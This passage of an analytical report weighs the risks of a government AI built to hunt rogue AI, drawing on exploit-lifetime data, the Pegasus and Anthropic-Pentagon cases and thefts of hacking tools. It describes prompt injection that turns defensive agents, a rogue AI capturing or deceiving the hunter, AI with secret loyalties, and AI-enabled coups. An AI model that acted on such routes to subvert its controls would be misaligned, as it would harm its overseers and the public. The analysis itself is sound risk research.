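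A stock of zero-days therefore loses its usefulness fairly slowly, but a weapon that needs several of them at once loses it faster. Stuxnet used four zero-days. If each of four flaws has an independent 5.7% chance of becoming public in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 21%.

Herr and his co-authors found higher rates of rediscovery. They collected more than 2,600 flaws from the records of Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and counted how often two different parties reported the same one. The overall rate was 12.7%, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. These figures correct the first version of the paper, which counted some Chrome reports as rediscoveries when they came from Google's automated testing or from one person reporting twice.

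The two studies are compatible because they cover different sets of flaws. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people report to software makers. Ablon and Bogart studied a private stock, and they suggest that developers of private exploits look for different flaws and use different methods. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out a gap in the RAND figures, which count only flaws that became public. An operator also needs to know how often a rival finds the same flaw and keeps it secret.

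Some people in the trade report much shorter lifetimes for exploits. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Logan Brown, whose company Exodus Intelligence sells zero-days, said they last about one year on average, with a range from one month to three years. Even in RAND's data, exploits that the group had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average.

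Replacing exploits costs money. In *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, Tierney, Wilson and colleagues estimated how long flaws stay usable in nine kinds of product. The median ranged from 58 days for web development software to 1,169 days for home networking equipment and similar devices. These estimates are probably too low, since the sample contains only flaws that somebody had already found and patched. Using a simulation based partly on these data, they estimated that keeping at least five weapons working would cost roughly $125 million to $375 million over five years.

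Smeets argues in *A Matter of Time* that cyber weapons are transitory, meaning they can cause harm only for a limited time. How long depends on the flaw they exploit, the attacker's access, the payload, and the skills of both attacker and defender. He concludes that this favours great powers and that cyber weapons must be funded differently from conventional weapons, presumably because a government has to keep paying for replacements.

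If exploits last only a year, a thief who copies the stock gets about a year's use from it, which makes the third premise less worrying. But an operator who wants the hunter to work on any given day has to keep buying or developing exploits. Each new batch involves more developers, sellers, tests and documents, which creates more opportunities for a leak.

### When an AI can find new exploits

Those lifetimes come from a period when AI models did little of the searching. In 2026, bug reports became much more frequent, at least for the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the world's computing. Willy Tarreau, a software developer quoted by Willison (2026), recalls that the kernel's security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. By April 2026, it received five to ten a day, and most were correct. Duplicate reports, in which different people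 had found the same bug, had also begun to arrive every day, which he says had never happened before.

A month later, Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux kernel development, complained that people were finding the same things with the same tools. According to kernel documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers often use AI to find the same bug on the same day.

If two strangers can find the same flaw on the same day, an operator can't count on it staying secret for six years. The kernel may be an extreme case, since anyone can read its code and search it with an AI model. An operator with a better model might also find flaws that everyone else misses. Even so, the old figures probably overstate how long a new zero-day will stay secret in popular open software.

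Software makers also have to repair the flaws, which seems to take much longer than finding them. *AI Broke Vulnerability Management*, an article on a security vendor's forum, cites a May 2026 update in which Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had used the model Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in one month. One flaw the model found, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. More than 99% of the flaws it found were still unpatched when the article appeared. The 99% figure is second-hand and comes from a company that sells security products, but a large backlog is plausible when so many flaws are found in a month.

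Attackers are exploiting flaws before the patches arrive. The Zero Day Clock, a project that tracks exploited flaws, measures the time from a flaw's publication to the first detected attack. According to IT Brief UK, the average fell from 21.5 days in 2025 to minus eight hours on 23 July 2026, so on average the first detected attack now comes before publication. The average covers only flaws with detected attacks, so it doesn't describe flaws in general.

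An operator whose AI can find flaws and write exploits on demand needs few stored exploits, or none, because it can deploy the model's weights and have the AI look for a way in. In the RAND data, people took a median of 22 days to turn a known flaw into a working exploit. Mythos 5.1, with its safeguards off, wrote working exploits in nearly every attempt at Anthropic's Firefox test.

The operator could then rely on the weights, which do not wear out, instead of the exploits, which age fastest. A thief who took the weights could keep producing exploits until defenders had fixed most of the flaws the model could find. Defenders with better models might eventually do that, but it could take years because of the backlog of unpatched flaws. The third premise is therefore stronger for an AI hunter than for a conventional stock of exploits.

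### Stealth, persistence and stakes

An operator who holds a perishable weapon also has to decide when to use it. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, offer a simple mathematical model of this choice. The owner has one "resource", a means of exploiting a particular target's computers, and each year sees how much is at stake. Using the resource brings a gain but may reveal it, and waiting risks losing it to a patch. The model has these terms:

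- persistence, *P*, is the probability that the resource still works next year if the owner does not use it;
- stealth, *S*, is the probability that it still works next year if the owner does use it;
- the stakes are the gain from using it now, which the owner knows for this year but can only estimate for later years;
- the threshold, *T*, is the lowest stakes at which the owner will use it;
- the discount rate, *w*, is the present value of one unit of gain a year from now.

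Let *q* be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, and *G* the average gain when they do. The value of the resource, *V*, is then

*V* = *q*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *q*)*wPV*

The first part covers the years in which the owner uses it, and the second covers the years in which the owner waits. Solving for *V* gives

*V* = *qG* / [(1 − *wP*) + *qw*(*P* − *S*)]

The owner chooses the threshold that maximizes *V*. Axelrod and Iliev give an example in which a die roll sets each year's stakes, from one to six, and *w* is 0.9. If *P* is 0.8 and *S* is 0.4, the best policy is to act on a roll of three or more, which gives a *V* of 5.77. Acting every year gives 5.47, and waiting for a six gives 2.94. If *P* falls to 0.1 and *S* to 0.05, the owner should act immediately whatever the roll, because the resource will probably be gone next year.

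Waiting makes more sense when the stakes are occasionally very large. If the six faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and *P* and *S* are again 0.8 and 0.4, the best threshold for using the capability rises from the third face to the fourth. A hunter kept only for a rogue AI is an extreme case, since its owner plans not to use it for anything less serious.

Axelrod and Iliev use a Chinese trade embargo to illustrate the danger of using a capability too early. In 2010 China supplied 97% of the world's exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics. It stopped the exports during a dispute with Japan over a detained trawler captain. Japan released him within three days, but then Japan, the United States and others invested in new sources, so China could not repeat the threat. A government that used its hunter on a minor rogue AI might similarly show later rogue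 AIs, or their developers, what to defend against.

Fast discovery of flaws could also tempt an owner to use a weapon early. Axelrod and Iliev conclude from their model that when more people search for flaws, persistence falls, which lowers the best threshold for use, so owners use their resources sooner. An operator whose exploits would probably be useless next year has a reason to use them on an ordinary rival this year.

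If the hunter can replace its own exploits, the operator has a different incentive, but it also favours more use. Using one exploit then barely reduces the operator's ability to act later, so *S* is close to *P*. With both at 0.8 in the die example, the best policy is to act every year, which gives a value of 12.5. Perishability normally gives the owner a reason to save a weapon for something important, and Smeets suggests that this may help explain why states have used cyber weapons less than cyber espionage. A tool that replenishes itself would largely remove that reason. The owner might still hold back to avoid retaliation or setting a precedent, but Axelrod and Iliev would count those risks as reductions in the gain.

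Even conventional cyberweapons can keep working after they are used. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* explains that a weapon stops working only after the victim detects the attack, finds the flaw, analyses the weapon and produces a patch. An attacker who hides the weapon well can use it again in the meantime.

### The asteroid deflection dilemma

Astronomers have also argued about whether to build a dangerous defence before anyone needs it. In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, Sagan and Ostro (1994) considered proposals to deflect asteroids with nuclear explosions. An asteroid about 1.5 kilometres across could kill more than a billion people, but such collisions happen only once every few hundred thousand years. Sagan and Ostro put the odds of discovering such a threat during the 21st century at about 1 in 5,000.

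A system that can push an asteroid off a collision course can also push a harmless one onto one. This is harder, but not by orders of magnitude. In 1994, astronomers knew of about 100 large asteroids that crossed Earth's orbit, and only about one of these a century would pass close enough to redirect. If a survey found nearly all of the estimated 2,000, an attacker might need only a few years to find a suitable one and send it towards Earth. One candidate, 1991 OA, was due to pass in 2070, and about 60 megatons of explosions could steer it into Earth.

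Sagan and Ostro thought misuse was probably much more likely than a natural impact, though they had no measured probability for it. A 1 in 5,000 chance of an impact over a century is about 1 in 500,000 a year, so misuse could be extremely unlikely and still be the greater danger.

They proposed looking for asteroids first and delaying the deflection system until someone found a threatening one. A survey with six telescopes would cost about $300 million and find more than 95% of the large asteroids within 30 years. It would probably give decades of warning, so waiting would barely reduce safety. The technology would also become cheaper and safer in the meantime.

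A common reply is that an asteroid makes a bad weapon. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* argues that the danger is not pressing, because any state able to redirect an asteroid could probably build nuclear missiles. Missiles arrive within an hour, while an asteroid might take years and give other states time to respond. Sagan and Ostro accepted part of this, noting that other countries would watch a suitable asteroid closely and might detect the explosions. But they also worried about leaders whom retaliation would not deter, such as Hitler, who in 1945 ordered the destruction of what the German people needed to survive.

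The proposal to wait is harder to defend for comets, because a comet from far beyond the planets may give only a few months of warning. Sagan and Ostro estimated that comets make up as much as a quarter of the serious impact hazard. They still opposed building a defence, because it would cost more than the world could afford and bring risks that seemed even less acceptable. They hoped detectors placed far from the Sun would one day provide more warning.

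Governments have since tested asteroid deflection without keeping a system ready. In 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small moon of an asteroid, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. The impact destroyed the spacecraft, so engineers kept the knowledge from the test but had no working system left that someone could steal.

A hunter/killer AI, like the asteroid deflection system, can be used for both defence and attack. Misuse of a hunter is much easier to imagine than a diverted asteroid, because people attack computers every day. But few people who take rogue AI seriously would put its yearly probability as low as 1 in 500,000. Sagan and Ostro could show that the risk of misuse might exceed the natural danger without estimating that risk closely, but nobody can do the same for a hunter.

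The biggest difference from asteroid defense is warning time. A rogue AI might give its opponents only hours, while even a comet, which gives less warning than an asteroid, gives months. The players in RAND's exercises took about a week to learn that AI agents were responsible. An operator who starts building a hunter at that point may not finish until the rogue AI has spread everywhere it can.

### Building in advance or on demand

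Whether an operator can safely wait depends on how much work remains when the emergency begins. Someone has to provide a model capable of breaking into computers, find working exploits, supply computing power, and teach the hunter to recognise its target. The operator also has to test the whole system and get permission to release it.

AI has made some of this much faster. If a model can find exploits in hours, an operator no longer needs to store them for years. Unless a rogue AI came from an unknown developer or has improved a great deal since it escaped, its developer probably has a model of similar ability available, and might have a newer one. Using a copy of the escaped model would be risky because it might share whatever fault made the original go rogue, so a different model would be better.

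This makes the proposal to delay more practical than it would seem from the warning time alone. A government could leave the attack capability in general-purpose models that companies keep for other reasons, and turn one of them into a hunter only in an emergency. Someone could steal those models, but that risk exists whether or not anyone plans a hunter. The government would avoid keeping an additional set of weights trained for destruction, along with the staff, documents and control software it would need.

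Testing is the hardest part to leave until the emergency. An operator who has never tried the hunter on realistic networks won't know how often it mistakes an ordinary program for the rogue AI, or whether it will stop when told to. The operator could learn some of this beforehand from tests on isolated networks, but would have to assemble the hunter to run them. If the operator deleted it after each round of tests, it might exist for only a few weeks a year. At a 3% yearly risk, four weeks of exposure each year would cut the ten-year chance of a loss from 26% to a little over 2%, provided that the tests were no riskier than storage. They might well be riskier, since the weights would be decrypted and running the whole time.

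## Redirection by operators and seizure by intruders

The fourth premise is that some form of loss or misuse of the tool is likely enough to matter. Protecting the model weights from theft addresses only part of this risk, because the tool's own operators can redirect it, or an intruder can seize it, without any copy leaving the data centre.

### Who decides what counts as hostile

A hunter/killer AI attacks whatever its operator has labelled hostile. The label would probably be a set of files containing samples of the rogue AI's code, the network addresses it uses, and perhaps a written description for the hunter to interpret. The operator can't prevent redirection by locking these files, because someone must be able to update them quickly if the rogue AI adapts and stops matching the old description. A malicious edit may also look much like the legitimate edits engineers made the same day.

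The engineer who maintains the list has the most direct access to it. An executive doesn't need access, because he can order the engineer to change it and replace one who refuses. After an election, a new government can inherit the hunter without having made the promises under which the old one built it. If a private company runs the hunter, a court or ministry may have the legal power to make the company change the label.

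The word "hostile" is also easy to stretch. Many officials would call a rival country's military AI hostile even if it was under tight human control and therefore not rogue. A government that licenses AI models could declare every unlicensed copy out of control, including those its critics use. It could do this without announcing that the hunter had a new purpose.

In a crisis exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, attribution of the attack emerged as a key need for shaping the international response. Whoever decides which AI is responsible for an attack also chooses the defensive AI's target. An operator acting in bad faith could claim to know which AI was responsible, and outsiders would struggle to check the claim, since the evidence would probably be secret and attribution is hard even when everybody wants the right answer.

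### Disabling everyone else's AI

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power, including in an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects.

*AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators rely on other people, because armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants, and these people can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could do the same work, a leader would no longer need those people. The paper warns about systems that are better than the top human experts in the fields that matter for taking power, including cyber offence.

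They identify three risk factors, and a hunter could involve all of them:

- An AI workforce could be loyal to an institution's leader personally. A hunter that obeys whoever gives the orders comes close to this already.
- An AI could have a secret loyalty that is hard to detect. Someone who helped train the hunter could make it spare certain systems, or obey a hidden command, and ordinary tests might never reveal this.
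- A few people could have exclusive access to the capabilities that make a coup possible. A secret military programme tends to produce exactly this situation.

A hunter also adds a danger of its own. Plotters with strong AI would normally face rival companies, newspapers, courts and the rest of the army, whose own AI could help them notice the plot and organise against it. If the plotters used a hunter to disable AI on their opponents' machines, they wouldn't need the best AI in the country, because theirs would be the only one still working.

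This argument has weak points. It concerns AI systems more capable than people, which may not arrive soon. Disabling computers also doesn't put anyone in control of a parliament building or an army barracks. Opponents could restore their systems from backups, and if AI suddenly failed everywhere except in the president's office, it would look suspicious. A coup is harder to imagine than a government weakening its critics' AI for a few days before an election or damaging a foreign competitor.

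A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI-enabled coups* warns that the plotters might also lose control of their AI. They would have to trust it to take power and could not easily have people supervise it at the same time, so misaligned AI systems could take power for themselves. With a hunter, the staff who would object to an unlawful target are also the ones who would notice if the hunter began choosing its own targets.

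### Pegasus

Some operators of the spying program Pegasus have redirected it from the narrower purpose they bought it for. NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells Pegasus to governments. The program can take over a phone without any action by the owner, read the messages, and switch on the microphone. NSO says customers may use it only against terrorism and serious crime, and Israel's defence ministry licenses the exports.

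Customers have used Pegasus on many other people. In 2021 Amnesty International examined 67 phones whose numbers appeared on a leaked list, and found signs of infection or attempted infection on 37. The list included journalists and human rights activists. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had hacked the phone of the Polish politician Krzysztof Brejza 33 times in 2019, while he was running the opposition's election campaign. After a change of government, Poland's justice minister told parliament that the country's services had used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Some of them may well have been genuine criminal suspects, whose cases would have given the services a good reason to keep the tool.

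To do this, the customers only had to change the phone numbers they targeted with the product they had bought, which worked as designed. They did not need to break into NSO or steal anything.

NSO sometimes acted against a customer. In 2020 it learned that someone had used Pegasus on the phones of Princess Haya of Jordan and her lawyers in London, and it later ended the customer's contract. A British court found that the hacking had the authority of her former husband, the ruler of Dubai. A supplier can enforce its rules this way if customers still depend on it for access or updates, but a government that builds its own AI to destroy other AI systems has no supplier to cut it off.

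Pegasus also had a limit on scale that a hunter would lack. NSO sold the right to monitor a certain number of phones, and officers had to choose each one. A hunter would attack every machine that fits a description, so changing one line of that description could redirect it against thousands of owners.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, went to court after a dispute over who sets the limits on a powerful model. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the best account of the facts.

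Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was already looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, though it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions were only contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used its models. A monitoring program attached to the government version scored the risk of each request, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores.

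In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace the restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions.

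Anthropic refused. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon then designated the company a risk under two laws.

The courts have disagreed about this. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic had secret access to models it had already delivered. The judge noted that a few days before Hegseth declared the company a threat, he had proposed treating it as essential to national security.

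On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other law, FASCSA. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority found it reasonable to worry that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result. It also held that the law did not require bad intent, though the dissenting judge disagreed. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's training could constrain the department's operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. The majority attributed the order to the contract dispute and found no connection with Anthropic's public advocacy.

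The Californian injunction still blocks the first designation, and the second remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018.

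None of this shows that the Pentagon misused Claude. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that work without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Thayer (2026) also makes a serious case for the government's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that the military faces uncertainty in its operations when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of an important system. If a company could veto uses of a hunter, an unelected executive would have a say over whom the weapon attacks, which is another way it could be redirected.

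The dispute still shows that a supplier's targeting rule may offer little protection once a government wants to remove it. The Pentagon had several ways to do so, including compelling the company and buying from a competitor. "All lawful uses" would be an especially weak rule for a hunter, since an attack on a foreign company's AI might be legal under the operator's own law.

The appeals court's reasoning also affects refusals that a developer trains into the weights. If a government can exclude a supplier because its model might refuse an order, suppliers have a commercial reason to build models that don't refuse, and the hunter a defence ministry prefers to buy may be the easiest to redirect.

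### Law, audit and divided command

Supporters of a hunter can reply that laws would restrict what its operators may attack, auditors would read the logs, and the operators could divide command so that no single person could launch it.

These restraints work on some people. In 2013 the inspector general of the National Security Agency, the main American agency for intercepting communications, reported 12 confirmed cases since 2003 of people deliberately misusing its surveillance systems. On his first day with access, one man searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend. An audit caught him four days later. An engineer who secretly added his own target to a hunter's list would face a similar risk of discovery.

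Audits do much less to restrain the people who run the institution. Polish courts approved surveillance requests in the Pegasus years, but judges have said that the requests omitted what kind of tool the officers would use. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights found that Poland's law on secret surveillance lacked adequate safeguards. The minister gave his count of 578 targets only after voters replaced the government. Much of the earlier evidence came from outside researchers, who could examine victims' phones because the phones still existed. A redirected hunter might erase the AI system it attacked along with most traces of the attack.

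Courts did provide a remedy in the Anthropic case, but the Californian judgment came six months after Trump's order. A hunter could finish an attack before a judge had read the first filing. Courts may also be least willing to intervene when a hunter is in use. In April the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court was reluctant to manage "how, and through whom," the department obtained AI during an active military conflict. A rogue AI emergency would give judges the same reason to hold back.

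Command is divided only if the people who share it are independent of each other. American nuclear crews need two people to carry out a launch order, but both must obey a valid order from the president. This prevents an unauthorised launch but not one ordered by a reckless president. Anthropic was independent of the Pentagon, so its two restrictions divided authority over Claude. Hegseth objected to that independence, telling the company that the department's other suppliers would never have a veto over the department.

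These cases can't show how often redirection happens, because misuse gets reported, while a government that keeps a dangerous tool for 20 years and uses it properly may never disclose it. The cases do suggest that audits protect better against misuse by subordinates than by leaders. An operator who keeps a hunter through several changes of government is therefore relying on the restraint of future leaders, whoever they are.

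### Taking command of the tool where it runs

Seizing a hunter may be easier than stealing it. A thief has to move a very large file out of a guarded network, while an intruder who has reached the control system only has to send an order. Encrypting the stored weights doesn't help once the hunter is running. The intruder also gets the operator's computing power, and the victims will trace the attack back to the operator. But if staff notice the seizure, they can end it by disconnecting the machines, which leaves the intruder without a copy.

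In 2004 and 2005, intruders took control of a system built for police wiretaps. They listened to about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's network in Greece, including those of the prime minister and several of his ministers. *The Athens Affair*, by Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis, reconstructs how they did it. The network's telephone exchanges, made by Ericsson, contained software for lawful interception. Vodafone had not bought the companion program that lets officials order taps and keeps a record of them. The intruders planted software that switched on the interception functions directly. When someone used a tapped phone, the exchange sent a copy of the conversation to one of a set of prepaid phones.

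The intruders could therefore use the exchange's own equipment to copy the calls. Vodafone's network could intercept calls but lacked the component that would have recorded the interceptions. The operation lasted for months and was discovered by accident, when an update to the planted software disrupted text message delivery. It is still unclear whether an insider helped.

Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that American officials link to the Chinese government, had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies by the end of 2024. A 1994 law requires such companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. The FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency said the intruders had taken call records and the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The agencies said the intruders had also copied information about law enforcement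 requests made under court orders.

Officials have not said that Salt Typhoon used the police systems to start its own wiretaps, so the case is weaker evidence of seizure than the Greek one. But a foreign government can benefit from just reading a list of wiretap requests, because it may learn which of its spies the FBI has noticed. Similarly, an intruder who could read a hunter's target list but not control the hunter would learn which copies of a rogue AI the defenders had found and which they had missed.

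The amount of damage depends on how many machines the seized system can reach. In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to the sensor on its customers' computers and withdrew it after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. The accident shows how widely a defensive product can spread a single mistaken instruction, though no attacker was involved and it doesn't show that one could have sent the update. Many companies also run device-management systems that can erase a lost laptop remotely. An intruder with a senior administrator's account could use such a system to erase every laptop it manages.

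CrowdStrike's sensor had a large reach from the start because customers had installed it themselves. A hunter in storage can access almost nothing, but it gains access with each machine it breaks into. The hunter's control system would be most valuable to an intruder in the middle of an emergency, when the hunter might reach millions of machines and its staff would be too busy to look closely at an unusual order.

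### Defensive agents that attackers can turn

An intruder may be able to redirect the hunter without entering its control system, by planting instructions in something the hunter reads. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now, an American research institute, demonstrated this weakness in popular AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. They gave the agents a common defensive job, checking the security of software from an untrusted source. An attacker could use prompt injection in that software to make an agent run commands on the user's machine, despite the agent's safeguards.

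AI Now thinks developers can't fix this within the model, because current language models can't reliably tell safe instructions from untrusted data. It advises organisations not to use such agents in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. It also doubts that human approval is an adequate safeguard, because people short of time tend to approve whatever the agent proposes.

One demonstration doesn't show how often such attacks succeed or rule out a future safeguard that stops them. The general advice may also be too strong for a company that runs an agent on an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it. A hunter is in a much worse position, because it has to examine machines that an enemy controls and needs permission to run destructive commands there. Its operator could separate the part that reads from the part that acts and check everything that passes between them.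 That would slow the hunter down, which is the same trade-off between control and strength that worried Vermeer.

### Capture by the rogue AI

The rogue AI itself is the enemy in control of those machines. Vermeer warns that it could exploit weaknesses in the tool sent against it, and that the tool might become "a secondary problem", but he doesn't describe an outright takeover. *How to kill a rogue AI*, a retelling of his proposals on the Ukrainian news site 112.ua, goes further and suggests that the rogue AI could try to use the tool for its own benefit.

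A rogue AI could turn the hunter against innocent systems without controlling it. If the rogue AI knows roughly what the hunter looks for, it can plant those signs on a hospital's servers and let the hunter destroy them. A few such mistakes might persuade the operator to withdraw the tool. Digital vermin are easier to capture than a centrally run hunter, because they run on machines that the rogue AI may already control. To subvert a hunter whose weights stay in the operator's data centre, the rogue AI would have to break in through the hunter's connection or deceive the hunter through what it reads.

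It is unclear how much the rogue AI would gain. By assumption it can already break into computers, so the hunter's general skills may add little. The hunter's exploits could be more useful, especially any zero-days that the rogue AI had not found. The hunter's data centres would be the most valuable, because capturing them would give the rogue AI the advantage in computing power that Vermeer hoped the hunter would have.

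If the rogue AI captured the hunter, it could also gain access that it had no way to get alone. In an emergency, a government might ask companies to let the hunter through their defences so that it could clean their machines faster. Some of the companies that agreed would have kept the rogue AI out until then, and it could now use the hunter's permission to enter their networks.

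## Theft of the system and its parts

If an intruder seizes a hunter/killer AI, the operator can end the intruder's control by disconnecting the machines it runs on. This doesn't work against a thief who has a working copy somewhere the operator can't reach. Nobody is publicly known to have built one of these systems, so there is no record of how often they would be stolen. The nearest evidence is about the theft of hacking tools from governments and their contractors, and of AI models from companies.

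A thief does not need the whole system. The exploits and the model are each useful without the other, and someone could connect the control software to a different model. The best-documented thefts are of exploits.

### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced that it had hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). It published some of them as proof and tried to auction the rest. The auction attracted little money, and the group released more tools in batches over the following months. On 14 April 2017 it published a collection of Windows exploits, including one called EternalBlue.

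EternalBlue used a flaw in an old Windows protocol for sharing files over a network. An attacker could run code on a vulnerable computer by sending it specially made messages, without needing a password or a mistake by the user. Former NSA employees told the Washington Post that the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years.

Microsoft had issued a patch on 14 March, a month before the leak. According to the Washington Post, the NSA had warned the company after learning of the theft. Owners therefore had 59 days to install the patch before the first big attack, and many did not.

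That attack, on 12 May, was WannaCry, a worm that spread using EternalBlue, encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that it hit more than 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries. Nearly all the infected computers that Kaspersky observed ran Windows 7, for which the patch had been available the whole time. In England, WannaCry disrupted about a third of hospital trusts, and the government later put the cost to the health service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage vary widely, and some reach several billion dollars. A British researcher may have prevented worse damage when he noticed that the program checked for a particular web address before encrypting anything. He registered the address, and most copies stopped. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

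NotPetya followed on 27 June. The attackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it scrambled computers so that victims could not recover their data by paying the ransom. It spread using two leaked NSA exploits, one of them EternalBlue, and passwords collected from infected machines. The passwords also let it enter patched computers, so one unpatched machine could expose a whole company. The shipping company Maersk lost between $250 million and $300 million. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion, and several governments blamed Russian military intelligence.

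Some of this damage would have happened without the theft. The NotPetya attackers already had access to thousands of companies through the accounting program, and even without EternalBlue it would have spread further through the stolen passwords. WannaCry depended much more on the leaked exploit. The attackers in both cases were probably governments, which might eventually have found another exploit.

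It is still unclear who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools. Two people who had worked for the NSA were convicted of keeping secret material at home, but prosecutors did not charge either with supplying the group. Another possibility is that an NSA hacker left the tools on a server during an operation and someone else found them there.

### Peter Williams and Trenchant

Much more is known about how Peter Williams stole exploits from Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. Williams, an Australian, had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency before joining the business. Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* uses court records to reconstruct the theft.

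In April 2022 Williams opened an email account under the name John Taylor and offered an exploit to Operation Zero, a Russian company that buys and resells zero-days. The price was about $240,000 in cryptocurrency. He signed a separate contract for each tool he sold over the next three years, including one for $2 million in December 2023. The contracts usually promised further payments if the code kept working, and in one case he also sold his expertise, agreeing to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

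Trenchant kept its sensitive code on an air-gapped network, which had no connection to the Internet. Williams had legitimate access to the network. He copied the code to a portable hard drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney, then moved it to a personal computer. He removed anything that identified him or Trenchant and sent the code to the buyer.

Trenchant learned in October 2024, two and a half years after Williams's first sale, that a foreign broker had one of its components. That month Williams became general manager, and the company had him oversee the person running the internal inquiry. The inquiry concluded that nobody had broken into the secure network, though a former employee had improperly connected a device to the Internet. In February 2025 Williams suspended another employee, whom the company suspected of leaking exploits and later fired. The man says he did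 nothing wrong.

Williams agreed to one more sale, for $500,000, in June 2025, although he knew the FBI was investigating. He confessed that summer after agents confronted him with evidence. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing "at least eight" exploit components, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. A judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison on 24 February 2026, according to the department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. His contracts promised more than $4 million, of which he received at least $1.3 million.

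The harm is harder to establish than the theft. The US Treasury says that Operation Zero resold some of the tools to at least one unauthorised user, but has not named that user. Williams noticed that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians. A prosecutor said the tools would have given Russia access to millions of devices, which describes their potential rather than their actual use. Public court records do not identify the products, and the judge closed the part of the hearing that dealt with the harm to Trenchant and the intelligence agencies. The $35 million figure in the case is the company's financial loss, and Zetter Zero Day reports that Williams's lawyer complained of having too little chance to question the company's claimed losses.

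An air gap would protect a stored defensive AI from most outsiders but, as Williams showed, not from a trusted manager with a portable drive. Splitting access among staff would have made his theft harder. But a company that sells hacking tools has to let some employees handle them, and those who know the tools best can also sell them for the most money.

### Coruna

In Coruna's case the tool's movements are clearer than the way it changed hands. Coruna is a kit for breaking into iPhones. It contains 23 exploits, arranged into five chains that each take an attacker from a web page to deep control of the phone. It works on versions of Apple's iOS operating system released between September 2019 and December 2023. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) follows it through three users in one year:

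- In February 2025 Google captured parts of a chain that a customer of a commercial surveillance company was using in highly targeted operations.
- In summer 2025 a suspected Russian espionage group hid the same kit on many Ukrainian websites, including those of shops and industrial suppliers. The sites delivered it only to selected iPhone users in one location.
- At the end of the year a criminal group operating from China put it on a very large number of fake financial websites. These attacked any vulnerable iPhone that visited, wherever its owner lived.

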